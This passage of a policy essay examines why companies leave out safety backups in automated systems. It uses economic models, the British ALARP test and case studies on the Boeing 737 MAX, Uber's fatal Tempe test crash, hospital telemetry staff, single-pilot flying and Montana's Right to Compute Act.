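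There is a reasonable case for companies sharing a city's fire crews. Cities already pay for these crews, who also deal with broken-down cars that have human drivers, and one shared crew costs less than a separate recovery team at every company. But a company's decisions affect how often its cars need the crew, and a company that does not pay for the help has little reason to make its cars need it less often.

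Emergency crews are also a poor backup for a whole fleet, because an event like the blackout makes them busier just when many cars need help.

Charging companies for the crews' time would probably change little. At an invented rate of $100 an hour, the dispatchers' 2.6 hours of calls to Waymo that evening would cost the company $260. The delay to the blocked ambulance matters far more, and the patient bears the consequences. A charge would influence what a company spends on its own recovery staff only if it reflected the possible harm from delays.

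### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

Even a company that is legally liable for all the harm may not have enough money to pay for it. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of somebody with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm. A court cannot collect more than $30,000, so the other $70,000 has no effect on that person's decisions. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

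In Shavell's model, x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ is the loss if one happens. The best level of care for society is the x that minimises

x + p(x)ℓ

At that point, the last dollar spent on care reduces the average loss by one dollar. A company that is indifferent to risk and has assets y smaller than ℓ instead minimises x + p(x)y.

The table applies this to the invented $500 million loss and adds a cheaper backup that removes half the risk. The last three columns give the company's average yearly cost, in millions of dollars, for three levels of assets.

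| Choice | Price per year | Yearly chance of loss | Assets of $100m | Assets of $200m | Assets of $500m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | 0 | 1% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Cheap backup | 0.6 | 0.5% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Full backup | 2.0 | 0.1% | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The poorest company buys no backup, the middle one buys the cheap backup, and only the richest buys the full one. The richest company's choice is also the best for society, because that company counts the whole loss when it decides.

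Shavell found that the problem is smaller if a company is liable only when it has been negligent. Taking proper care then frees the company from liability as well as making an accident less likely. If courts treat the full backup as proper care, a company that buys it pays $2 million and nothing more, whatever its assets. A company with $300 million would then buy the full backup, but it would choose the cheap one if it had to pay for every accident.

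Liability insurance can help, but companies with few assets have less reason to buy it. The person with $30,000 would spend 70% of the premium on cover for losses that the victim would otherwise bear. Insurance also makes a company more careful only if the insurer can check what the company does. An inspector can easily see a second generator, but would find it much harder to tell whether the night shift could run a waterworks by hand.

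Fear of ruin can instead make people more careful. In *A note on judgment proofness and risk aversion*, Friehe (2007) showed that some risk-averse people who could not pay for all the harm may spend more on care than some who could. A lack of assets also does not explain every missing backup. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, could easily pay for the delays that Waymo's cars caused in San Francisco.

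### Rivals, short careers and distant buyers

Competition discourages a company from paying for a backup that its customers cannot see. If the invented company carries ten million taxi passengers a year, its $2 million backup costs 20 cents per passenger. The company can raise its fares and lose passengers to a rival without a backup, or keep its fares and accept a lower profit. A law requiring every company to have a backup would raise all their costs by a similar amount, so a manager could sensibly leave the backup out and still support such a law.

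The saving also appears in every year's budget, while the loss may never come. With a 1% yearly risk, a manager who cancels the backup and leaves after five years has a 95% chance of having saved $10 million without any accident. That clean record is very weak evidence that the decision was right, because the probability of a decade without a loss is about 90% if the yearly risk is 1%, and 99% if the risk is ten times smaller. *ALARP "at a glance"*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists ongoing costs set against "remote chances of one-off events" among the factors that make safety decisions hard.

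The buyer is often not the person in danger. For example, a hospital chooses the ventilator that a patient depends on. Its purchasing department has to meet a budget and would probably value a second power supply less than the patient would.

Train purchases have a milder version of this problem, since the organisation that orders a train is not always the one that will run it. In 2025 Britain's rail regulator, the ORR, recommended that whoever leads a purchase should involve the future operator before the design is final. Godfrey and Hines (2026), in *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail*, reported that operators were leading the purchases the ORR had examined. Early involvement also avoids expensive late changes. For example, adding a second brake circuit to a drawing costs much less than fitting one to a finished vehicle. But involving operators solves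 only part of the problem, because they are not the passengers.

### When other companies are unprotected

Protection can also be worth less to a company when other companies have none. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) studied companies whose risk depends partly on what the others do. For identical companies, they found two stable outcomes over a wide range of costs and risks: either all invest in protection or none does.

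Two invented hospitals with linked computers show why. Protection costs each hospital $1.9 million a year, and a successful cyberattack costs it $10 million. An unprotected hospital has a 20% chance each year of a direct attack, which protection would prevent. If its neighbour is unprotected, a hospital also has a 10% chance each year of an attack that spreads from the neighbour, which its own protection cannot stop. A hospital suffers the loss at most once a year. The table gives each hospital's average yearly cost in millions of dollars.

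| | Neighbour protected | Neighbour unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital protects itself | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Hospital does not | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Each hospital is better off protecting itself only if its neighbour does too. Both would rather pay $1.9 million than $2.8 million, but neither wants to go first. With ten unprotected neighbours, protecting itself would save a hospital only about $0.7 million a year, because an attack would probably reach it anyway. Kunreuther and Heal found that in some situations a company's incentive to protect itself approaches zero as the number of unprotected companies grows.

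The two hospitals need only a credible promise from each other. Competition on price is different, because each company saves money by leaving the backup out whatever its rivals do.

A fully independent backup avoids the problem shown in the table, because it works wherever the failure began. But its owner can still suffer if its neighbours have no backup. If five hospitals lose the same supplier and only one has a backup, ambulances will take the other hospitals' patients there. The whole region then benefits from the backup, while the hospital that paid for it may run out of beds.

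### When leaving out a backup is the right decision

If the yearly chance of the $500 million loss in the first example were 0.2% instead of 1%, the backup would save society $0.9 million a year but still cost $2 million. A company that had to pay for all the harm would then be right to leave it out.

A second backup is harder to justify than the first. Once the first has reduced the average loss to $0.5 million a year, even a perfect second backup cannot save more than $0.5 million a year. A second backup can also introduce new hazards, as Sagan argued about extra guards at nuclear sites.

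Some duplicates provide almost no protection against the danger that matters. NATS's second flight-plan computer was useless against a bad input. After a collision between passenger trains at Salisbury, Network Rail considered changing equipment that can stop trains at red signals. Godfrey and Hines report that it decided the changes were not reasonably practicable and would not address the poor grip between wheels and rails that investigators had identified. After a derailment and a collision with a fallen tree, however, Network Rail accepted recommendations to manage trackside vegetation better, because the safety benefit outweighed the cost.

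Buying a backup also leaves less money for other safety measures. If a company can afford only one of the two, it should choose $2 million of training that would prevent $10 million of harm a year over a backup that would prevent $4.5 million. This justifies leaving out the backup only if the company spends the money on the training rather than keeping it as profit.

Delaying a service to install a backup can also lead to deaths. If a hypothetical self-driving taxi service would prevent 20 road deaths a year, a six-month delay would mean ten more deaths. If the backup then prevented one death every two years, it would take 20 years to make up for the delay. This is a strong argument for launching without the backup if the service is already much safer than human drivers and the company cannot install the backup any faster. The argument is weaker if the company can start on streets where a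 stopped car does little harm and add the backup before expanding.

### What a prevented death is worth

To compare a backup's benefits with its cost, analysts need a price for reducing the risk of death. They usually use the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their own risk of dying by one in 100,000, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives this figure for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At the current value, a backup that costs $2 million a year and only prevents deaths is worth buying if it prevents at least one every seven years.

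The British government calls its version the value of a prevented fatality. According to Transport Scotland's *Collision Costs*, the value used for road casualties covers pain and grief, lost enjoyment of life, lost output and medical costs. The British Treasury's appraisal guide, *The Green Book 2026*, says the measure puts a price on small changes in risk, not on a person's life, and is not intended for emergencies or rescues. An engineer can therefore use it to decide whether to install a second brake circuit, but not whether to rescue a trapped passenger.

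These values depend on what people can afford. Pega, Momen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* that analysts must therefore also examine how benefits and costs are distributed across populations. Otherwise, a waterworks backup could pass the test in a rich country and fail in a poor one, even if it prevented the same number of deaths at the same cost in both.

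### The British test of how much is enough

British law generally requires employers to reduce risks as far as is "reasonably practicable". Safety specialists call this level ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Court of Appeal defined the test in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*. An employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it, and may reject a measure only if that burden is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

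An ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects a measure once its cost exceeds its benefit. Under ALARP, a company may have to adopt a measure that costs several times its benefit. It can refuse only if

cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) sets no single factor by which a safety measure's cost must exceed its benefit before a company can leave it out, but it expects a higher factor for a greater risk. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant with a one-in-100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating this risk over the plant's 25-year life is worth £9,283. HSE considers a factor above ten unlikely, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000 on it.

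The sum is small for 20 deaths because the chance of an explosion during the plant's life is only one in 4,000. It also depends heavily on the value placed on each death. HSE's example uses a 2003 value of £1,336,800 per death, so the deaths account for £6,684 of the total. With the current American value they would account for $71,000, several times as much even after allowing for inflation and exchange rates.

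The hypothetical backup costs $2 million and prevents $4.5 million of harm, so it passes both tests. If the yearly chance of the loss were 0.1% instead, the backup would prevent only $0.45 million of harm, and its cost would be 4.4 times its benefit. It would then fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but ALARP with a factor of ten would still require it, provided the harm was to people's health and safety.

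The test corrects several of the incentives that lead companies to omit backups. Harm to the public counts as well as harm to staff, and HSE allows a company to count avoided call-outs of emergency services as a benefit. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), which uses the legal abbreviation for the same principle, adds three useful rules:

- Whether a company can afford a measure is irrelevant, so a lack of assets is no excuse.
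- A company has to assess the activity that could cause harm, not the total cost across all its equipment. By the same reasoning, a taxi company could not reject a backup brake circuit by multiplying its price by 1,000 cars.
- A company can usually remove an existing protection only if the risk or the understanding of it has changed, or if the cost of keeping it is clearly grossly disproportionate. A waterworks would need to show this before dismissing the technicians who can dose by hand.

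ALARP does not require every possible backup. HSE says inspectors who take a "belt and braces" approach, demanding one barrier after another, misunderstand the test.

The main weakness of comparing a backup's cost with its benefit is that the company usually makes the estimates. A company that wants to avoid a backup can choose a low probability of failure, and for a new autonomous system nobody may have enough data to prove it wrong. HSE partly guards against this by asking companies to test how much their results depend on uncertain inputs, some of which may be wrong by a factor of three or more. If a backup appears to cost 20 times its benefit and the limit is ten times, an error of that size could reverse the result, so HSE would not find the calculation compelling.

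Inspectors avoid many such arguments by comparing a company's precautions with recognised good practice. The company must follow that practice or do something at least as effective, and it cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify doing less. But a new technology may have no established good practice.

### Cutting costs within fixed safety limits

Engineers can also set the safety requirement first and look for savings afterwards. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, propose such a method for cars that drive themselves under set conditions without relying on a person to take over. The method has four steps:

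1. Engineers list what the car must be able to do in each condition, such as detecting objects in fog.
2. For each fault, they decide whether the car must keep driving in degraded mode or only carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which needs less equipment.
3. They reject every design that falls below the required performance, either overall or in one direction around the car.
4. They compare the costs of the designs that remain.

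No saving can compensate for failing the third step. This rule is stricter than a cost-benefit analysis, in which a large enough saving can justify lower safety.

Ferreira and Fallahi tried the method on an invented car with 18 components, including eight sensors and duplicate computers, networks and power supplies. The original design failed the directional check in six cases. The worst case was measuring the speed of objects ahead in fog after a radar failure. The design passed only after they changed it to make the car stop, instead of carrying on, after camera, radar and lidar (laser sensor) failures.

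Simply removing parts saved very little. The rear camera was the only component that could be removed, and none of the 612 cases with two components removed passed. Combining functions saved more. The cheapest design removed the rear lidar and gave part of its job to the front lidar, which reduced the car's lifetime cost by 5.55%. This design remained cheaper than the original under all 5,000 sets of cost assumptions tested, although the smallest saving was 0.75%.

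Ferreira and Fallahi chose the sensors' abilities, the safety thresholds and the costs to demonstrate the method, so these figures do not show that a manufacturer could remove a lidar from a real car. The 5,000 tests varied only the costs, so they do not show whether the remaining sensors would be good enough on a real road. They also do not give the probability of a real saving. The calculation also needs a separate model of faults that disable several sensors together.

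The cheapest design also requires the car to stop, instead of continuing, after four kinds of sensor fault. The cost model leaves out towing, recovery and the time the car is out of service. For a hypothetical car that costs $200,000 over its lifetime, the design would save $11,100. If each recovery cost $500, 22 extra stops would use up nearly all of the saving, without counting the cost to anyone stuck behind the car.

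Fixing the safety requirement first prevents engineers from trading safety for money later, but somebody still has to choose the requirement. In the invented car, perception has to keep 70% of its performance if the car continues after a fault, but only 50% if it stops. A company that chooses the lower requirement to save money, and treats every stop as safe, can pass the check while other drivers and emergency crews have to deal with its stopped cars.

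## In which cases was a backup left out, and was cost the reason?

A missing backup is evidence that a company put saving money ahead of safety only if records show that the company knew of the backup, could afford it, and rejected it because of cost or schedule, since delays also cost money. If nobody at the company thought of the backup, it was an engineering failure. If the backup would have interfered with other equipment, the company may have had a technical reason to leave it out.

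Evidence that a company left out a backup to save money needs to come from records made before the accident, because afterwards almost any missing part looks like a cheap precaution that somebody refused to pay for. Showing that the backup would have prevented the accident requires separate evidence.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2011 Boeing decided to put larger, more efficient engines on its 737 airliner instead of designing a new aircraft. Its rival Airbus was already selling the A320neo, and a congressional investigation later found that this competition pushed Boeing to cut costs and keep to its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

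The new engines changed how the 737 MAX handled when its nose was high. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which tilts the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the air, became too large. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the fuselage, but MCAS used only one at a time.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) reports that a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air aircraft on 28 October 2018. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to keep it up. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them to use two switches that cut power to the stabiliser's motor. They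 landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft without a third pilot. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A diver also died during the recovery work after the first crash, in Indonesia.

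In both crashes the sensor on the other side was working. Its reading differed from the faulty one by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air aircraft and almost 60 degrees on the Ethiopian one. Comparing the two readings would not have shown which was right, but the software could have switched MCAS off when they disagreed, because pilots can fly a 737 MAX without it.

Boeing later revised MCAS so that it stays off if the readings from the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It also acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it cannot push the nose down further than the pilots can pull it up. American regulators let the 737 MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. European regulators also pressed Boeing to add a third measurement of the angle, which software calculates from other instruments.

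Boeing knew that MCAS could use two sensors, because it had built a version for a military tanker that compared both. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether the MAX version was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Using both sensors on the MAX would have added no hardware cost, since every MAX already carried the second one.

It is harder to show that cost was the reason. The best evidence concerns pilot training. Boeing left MCAS out of the crew manuals and tried to persuade regulators not to require expensive simulator sessions, according to Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*. Less training made the aircraft cheaper for airlines to run, which helped Boeing win orders, as AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters* explains. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per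 aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, or $200 million for 200 aircraft. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting record a warning that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more training and a harder approval process.

The training mattered because the pilots were the fallback if MCAS failed. Boeing assumed they would respond to an unwanted activation in about four seconds, but in 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Six internal reports over several years recorded this, but Boeing never told its customers or the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to CBS News.

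Boeing says the aircraft met the FAA's rules. The FAA agreed, and the House Committee therefore concluded that the rules were inadequate. Boeing's engineers had judged that an unwanted activation would be less than catastrophic, partly because they expected pilots to respond quickly, so they considered one sensor sufficient. Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumption about response times was wrong, and in January 2020 it supported simulator training.

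On this account, Boeing's use of a single sensor seems to have been more a misjudgement than a way to save money, though cost may have encouraged the misjudgement. A design that switches MCAS off when the sensors disagree needs a cockpit warning and a procedure for pilots, and either could have led regulators to ask for more training. With the four-second assumption, Boeing could avoid that discussion, so managers had a financial reason not to question the assumption.

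If Boeing had understood the danger, it would have had no financial reason to leave out the backup. Suppose that avoiding extra training was worth $400 million to the company. The crashes and the grounding cost it more than $20 billion, so even a 2% chance of such a loss would have cancelled the saving. Boeing made the wrong choice even though it had to bear a large part of the harm itself, unlike a company that can leave most of it to others.

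Boeing meant an alert that tells pilots when the two sensors disagree to be standard, but a software error made it work only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for a separate display of the angle. Many people believe that Boeing charged extra for the alert itself, and the omission is often described as pure greed. Boeing discovered the error in 2017 and planned to correct it in 2020. Cost does not explain the error, although schedule may explain the three-year delay. The alert alone would not have stopped MCAS.

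### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system installed, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence:

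- 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's radar detected Herzberg. The software then classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier movements each time the classification changed, so it could not predict her path.
- 1.2 seconds before, the software recognised an emergency. Avoiding the collision would have taken harder braking than its design allowed, so it held back its response for one second.
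- 0.2 seconds before, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.
- 0.02 seconds before, the employee took hold of the steering wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The employee had been looking down for most of the last six seconds. A television programme was streaming to her phone throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the driving time looking towards the bottom of the centre console. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks and supervising its drivers poorly, and for doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention when automation works well.

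Two backups were missing that evening. The Volvo's built-in emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, and Uber had stopped putting a second employee in the passenger seat a few months earlier.

### Why the Volvo's emergency brakes were off

The early explanation was misleading because it treated two braking systems as one. In May 2018, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported from the NTSB's preliminary findings that emergency braking was off while the car was under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". That reason fits Uber's own software, which could have braked hard for objects that were not there, but it does not explain why Volvo's separate system was also off.

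Volvo and Uber gave the NTSB two technical reasons for that. The radars of both systems used the same frequencies, so each could have misread the other's signals. The car's brake unit also had no way to prioritize one command over the other if both systems sent one. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* also gives radar interference as the reason.

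Volvo later simulated the crash with its system switched on, using 20 variations of how Herzberg might have walked. The car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly by slowing down enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and had an interest in making its product look good, so the real chance of avoiding the crash was probably lower, though even a late slowdown could have saved her life.

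Uber knew about this backup and could probably have afforded to keep it, because after the crash it made Volvo's warning and braking systems work alongside its own. No published record suggests that cost or schedule was the reason for leaving it out. The two systems conflicted, and switching one off was the easy solution. The NTSB criticised Uber for doing so without replacing everything the Volvo system could do. For example, Uber could have let its own software brake as hard as possible once a crash was unavoidable, a change it made after the crash.

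### Why Uber withdrew the second employee

Uber used to put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's planned path and note unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs.

Uber told the NTSB that moving from two employees per car to one was an operational decision that let it increase the number of test cars, and that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person. In Tempe, it had 40 cars and 254 of these employees. They could cover twice as many shifts alone as in pairs, so Uber could collect more test data without hiring anyone.

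This case nearly passes the whole test. Uber was already using a second person, so it knew about the option and could evidently pay for it. By its own account, it gave up the second person partly to put more cars on the road. The defence about the tablet is reasonable for note-taking, but a tablet does not replace a person who could notice that the driver is watching television.

Uber had reason to worry about employees using phones, because it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, even though it said it seldom checked the recordings. Its test unit had engineers working on the safety of the technology, but no separate division or manager for the safety of its operations and no formal safety plan, according to NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Perhaps nobody at Uber ever treated the second person in the car as a safety measure.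 If so, the company did not knowingly trade safety for speed, but only because it had not asked what the second person contributed.

Nobody can know whether a second employee would have prevented the crash, because that person might have been looking at the laptop at the critical moment. But few people would stream a television programme while driving next to a colleague, and the NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had enough time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. Uber returned to two people per car when it resumed testing.

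### Telemetry technicians in Springfield, Ohio

Mercy Health-Springfield Regional Medical Center is replacing dozens of telemetry technicians with new monitoring technology. Each technician watches the heart rhythms of many patients on screens and calls a nurse if something looks wrong. The local Springfield News-Sun first reported the change in November 2026, and Wilkins (2026) covered it for a national audience in *Community Outraged When Hospital Moves to Automate Healthcare Jobs With AI*.

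The hospital told the newspaper it was upgrading its monitoring "to bring critical information closer to the bedside". Patient data will go directly to the staff who provide care, which removes a step between an alarm and a nurse. The hospital statements Wilkins quotes do not mention AI, so it is unclear how much of the technicians' judgement will pass to software and how much to nurses.

A representative of the technicians' union, SEIU District 1199, told a local television channel that the union was meeting the hospital's managers to "determine next steps" for the affected staff. In these reports, the union gives no reasons for opposing the change. The safety objections come from Wilkins, who warns of more false alarms for nurses, greater exposure to network outages and cyberattacks, and less vigilance among staff who trust the machine.

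The hospital already employed technicians, so it knew that keeping them was an option and had presumably been able to pay them. It is unknown whether cost was the reason for the decision. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient monitoring at scale* advertises a paper in which one of the finance chiefs and the chief nursing officer of the hospital's parent company, Bon Secours Mercy Health, discuss patient monitoring under the heading of "controlling costs". But the advertisement doesn't mention Springfield or technicians, and nearly every hospital tries to control its costs. An internal budget or risk assessment for the Springfield decision would be much better evidence.

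It is also uncertain how good a backup the technicians were. They depended on the equipment, since they could not watch patients remotely if a network failure blanked their screens. They would be useful in other failures, such as when software stops passing on alarms but the heart traces still appear. They also have the skill to read those traces at the bedside. If 24 technicians each work 36 hours a week, about five are on duty at any time. A hospital without them would have to find five other people during an outage, most likely among its nurses.

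Technicians also miss emergencies. The Cleveland Clinic, which runs a central monitoring unit staffed by technicians, reported that the unit's rate of correctly detecting and reporting an impending cardiac arrest had risen from 79% to 84%. About one in six still went undetected or unreported. A system that sends alarms straight to nurses could do better or worse. The outcome at Springfield is unknown, and finding out would require comparing missed and late responses before and after the change.

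### One pilot in the cockpit

Airlines have openly considered using fewer pilots to save money. Large airliners need at least two pilots, and long-haul flights carry three or four so that they can take turns sleeping. Under a proposal called extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other rested, so a long flight could operate with two pilots. A more ambitious proposal would have only one pilot on board for the whole flight.

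Airlines could save a lot of money by removing a pilot from the cockpit. If a pilot costs $250,000 a year, and it takes five pilots to keep one seat filled on an aircraft that flies almost every day, removing one seat saves $1.25 million per aircraft a year, or $125 million for a fleet of 100. In 2017 the bank UBS estimated that airliners with no pilots at all could save the industry about $35 billion a year. Cathay Pacific worked with Airbus on flying the long-haul A350 with one pilot in the cockpit during the cruise. Supporters also argue that airlines struggle to recruit enough pilots, and that a pilot who has slept properly will be more alert for the landing.

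Past reductions in airline crews partly support their case. Airliners once carried a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots, and better equipment made all three unnecessary. When manufacturers wanted to drop the flight engineer, pilots' unions objected on safety grounds. A US presidential task force concluded in 1981 that two pilots were enough, and flying has become much safer since. But each of those reductions left two people who could fly the aircraft. With only one pilot, nobody else in the cockpit can notice that pilot's mistakes or take over if the pilot collapses.

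The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on both proposals. In 2025 it reported that, with current cockpit designs, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that having one pilot in the cockpit during the cruise was as safe as having two. The study found that a lone pilot might fall ill or doze off, would have no colleague to check their actions, and would need to leave the cockpit to use the toilet. A resting pilot woken in an emergency would also need time to become fully alert.

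In February 2024, the captain of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville went to the toilet, and the co-pilot lost consciousness while alone in the cockpit. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady for about ten minutes until the captain got back in and diverted to Madrid. Automation covered the gap, but the aircraft still needed a second pilot to land, and that pilot was awake and a few steps away.

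EASA kept the second pilot because there was not enough evidence that flying with one pilot would be equally safe. It did not find that single-pilot flights would cause more accidents, but airlines had to show that they could do without the second pilot. Uber needed no outside approval to remove the second employee, and at the hospital no outside body appears to have asked for similar evidence.

If flying with one pilot were just as safe as flying with two, the rule would make passengers pay for thousands of unnecessary pilots until somebody proved it. That seems acceptable for airliners, where one accident can kill hundreds of people and the existing arrangement works well. EASA's finding covers only current cockpits, so a design that could detect an ill pilot and land the aircraft by itself would need a new assessment.

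### How well does cost explain these cases?

The options were known in every case, and the companies could probably have afforded them. The evidence differs on whether cost or schedule decided.

| Backup | What happened to it | Did cost or schedule decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Second sensor for MCAS | Fitted to the aircraft, but MCAS ignored it | Probably contributed, through the wish to avoid training |
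| Simulator training for 737 MAX pilots | Boeing worked to avoid it | Yes, according to Boeing's own documents |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off whenever Uber's system drove | No evidence; both companies gave technical reasons |
| Second employee in Uber's cars | Withdrawn in autumn 2017 | Largely, since Uber wanted more cars on the road |
| Technicians in Springfield | Due to be replaced | Unknown |
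| Second pilot in the cockpit | Kept | Cost was a main reason for the proposal, but the regulator was not satisfied |

Cost is the most convincing explanation where a company saved on training and staff, because these cost money every year and a manager can cut them without redesigning anything. The role of cost is less clear for equipment. Boeing already had the second sensor and Uber already had the brakes, so neither company saved much on hardware by not using them. Making them work with the rest of the system, however, would have taken engineering time and perhaps caused a delay.

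Six backups from four organisations or industries are too few to show how common such decisions are. They are also unrepresentative, because people rarely investigate an omission until somebody dies. The House investigation into the 737 MAX received an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and Uber gave the NTSB detailed data from its cars. Nobody has examined the Springfield decision in that way, so "unknown" in the table may only mean that no investigator has seen the hospital's files.

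At a yearly risk of 1%, most companies that leave out a backup go many years without an accident, so nobody investigates whether their decision was sound or merely lucky.

Companies that have an accident are probably not typical. A company that neglects one backup may also neglect maintenance and training, which makes an accident more likely, so investigations probably make omissions look more reckless than they usually are. Investigations also reveal little about companies that have not yet had an accident. In testimony prepared for the US Senate, the NTSB (2019) said that Uber had improved but that the agency was still concerned about safety culture at the many other companies in the field.

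A regulator could get a better estimate by choosing companies at random and reading their decisions about backups, including decisions that never led to an accident. EASA's study comes closest to this among the cases here, because it examined a proposal to leave out a backup before any airline could do so.

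## What do laws require, and do they make companies pay for backups?

An airline has to convince EASA before it removes a pilot from the cockpit. Most other operating companies need nobody's approval to leave out a backup unless a law requires one. Such a law can impose three separate duties:

- Duty to stop: the company must be able to switch the system off.
- Duty to continue: the company must be able to provide the service without the system.
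- Duty to test: the company must demonstrate both abilities in practice.

Most of the laws below impose a duty to stop the system, but few clearly impose the other two duties. Stopping is usually the cheapest of the three to fulfil, since it takes a switch and a person with the authority to use it. A waterworks with a stop switch but no standby pumps fulfils this duty, but its town may run out of water four hours after a shutdown.

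| Law | Stop | Continue | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montana's SB 212, as introduced | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Montana's SB 212, as enacted | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Backup is optional | Tests of the AI, not of working without it |
| California's SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes | Only a duty to consider disruption | Outside audits, but no shutdown drill |
| California's 2026 vehicle rules | Yes | Partly | Test mileage and a safety case |
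| UN regulation on automated driving | Yes | A stop is an acceptable outcome | Track and road tests |

### How Montana's bill lost its backup requirement

State senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced SB 212 in January 2025, mainly to make it harder for Montana's government to restrict computing. The first version of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) also contained a section on AI that controls critical infrastructure. In little more than 100 words, it imposed all three duties on the "deployer", the organisation that uses the AI:

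1. The deployer had to be able to end the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time".
2. When shutting the AI down, it had to consider the disruption this might cause.
3. It had to review every year, and test, a policy with a fallback and a redundancy plan, so that it could run the facility without the AI.

A Senate committee held a hearing on 30 January and passed an amended bill on 25 February, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025). The amendment removed all three requirements, as shown in the marked-up text published by the Montana Legislature. Zolnikov requested the amendment himself, and the document gives no reason for it. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) quotes Zolnikov as saying that most states are going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering", but he was talking about AI regulation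 in general, not the amendment.

Montana's governor signed the bill in April 2025. The enacted section, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST. The deployer has to write the policy only after it starts using the AI, and there is no deadline. A plan prepared under federal rules also counts. The Act sets no penalty and does not require any authority to read the policy.

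The enacted version of the law requires operators only to consider the NIST framework, which recommends ways to deactivate an AI that misbehaves. This is a reasonable approach in some respects, because operators know their plants better than legislators do, and an operator who follows the framework carefully will plan for a shutdown. But operators don't have to follow it, and a policy written after launch comes too late to influence the contract with the supplier. An off switch is easiest to obtain while that contract is being negotiated.

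The amendment also narrowed the section to "critical" AI, meaning AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision". The final text enrolled by the Montana Legislature does not define "consequential decision", and it excludes AI that performs "a narrow procedural task". A waterworks could argue that setting a chlorine dose is such a task.

The Act lets the government restrict computing only for a "compelling" interest, and a less obvious change to its list of such interests may matter more in the long run. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The enacted version lists only making sure that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a later rule requiring a tested fallback might still survive in court, but its defenders would have to prove that the interest is compelling,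 which the original bill would have established.

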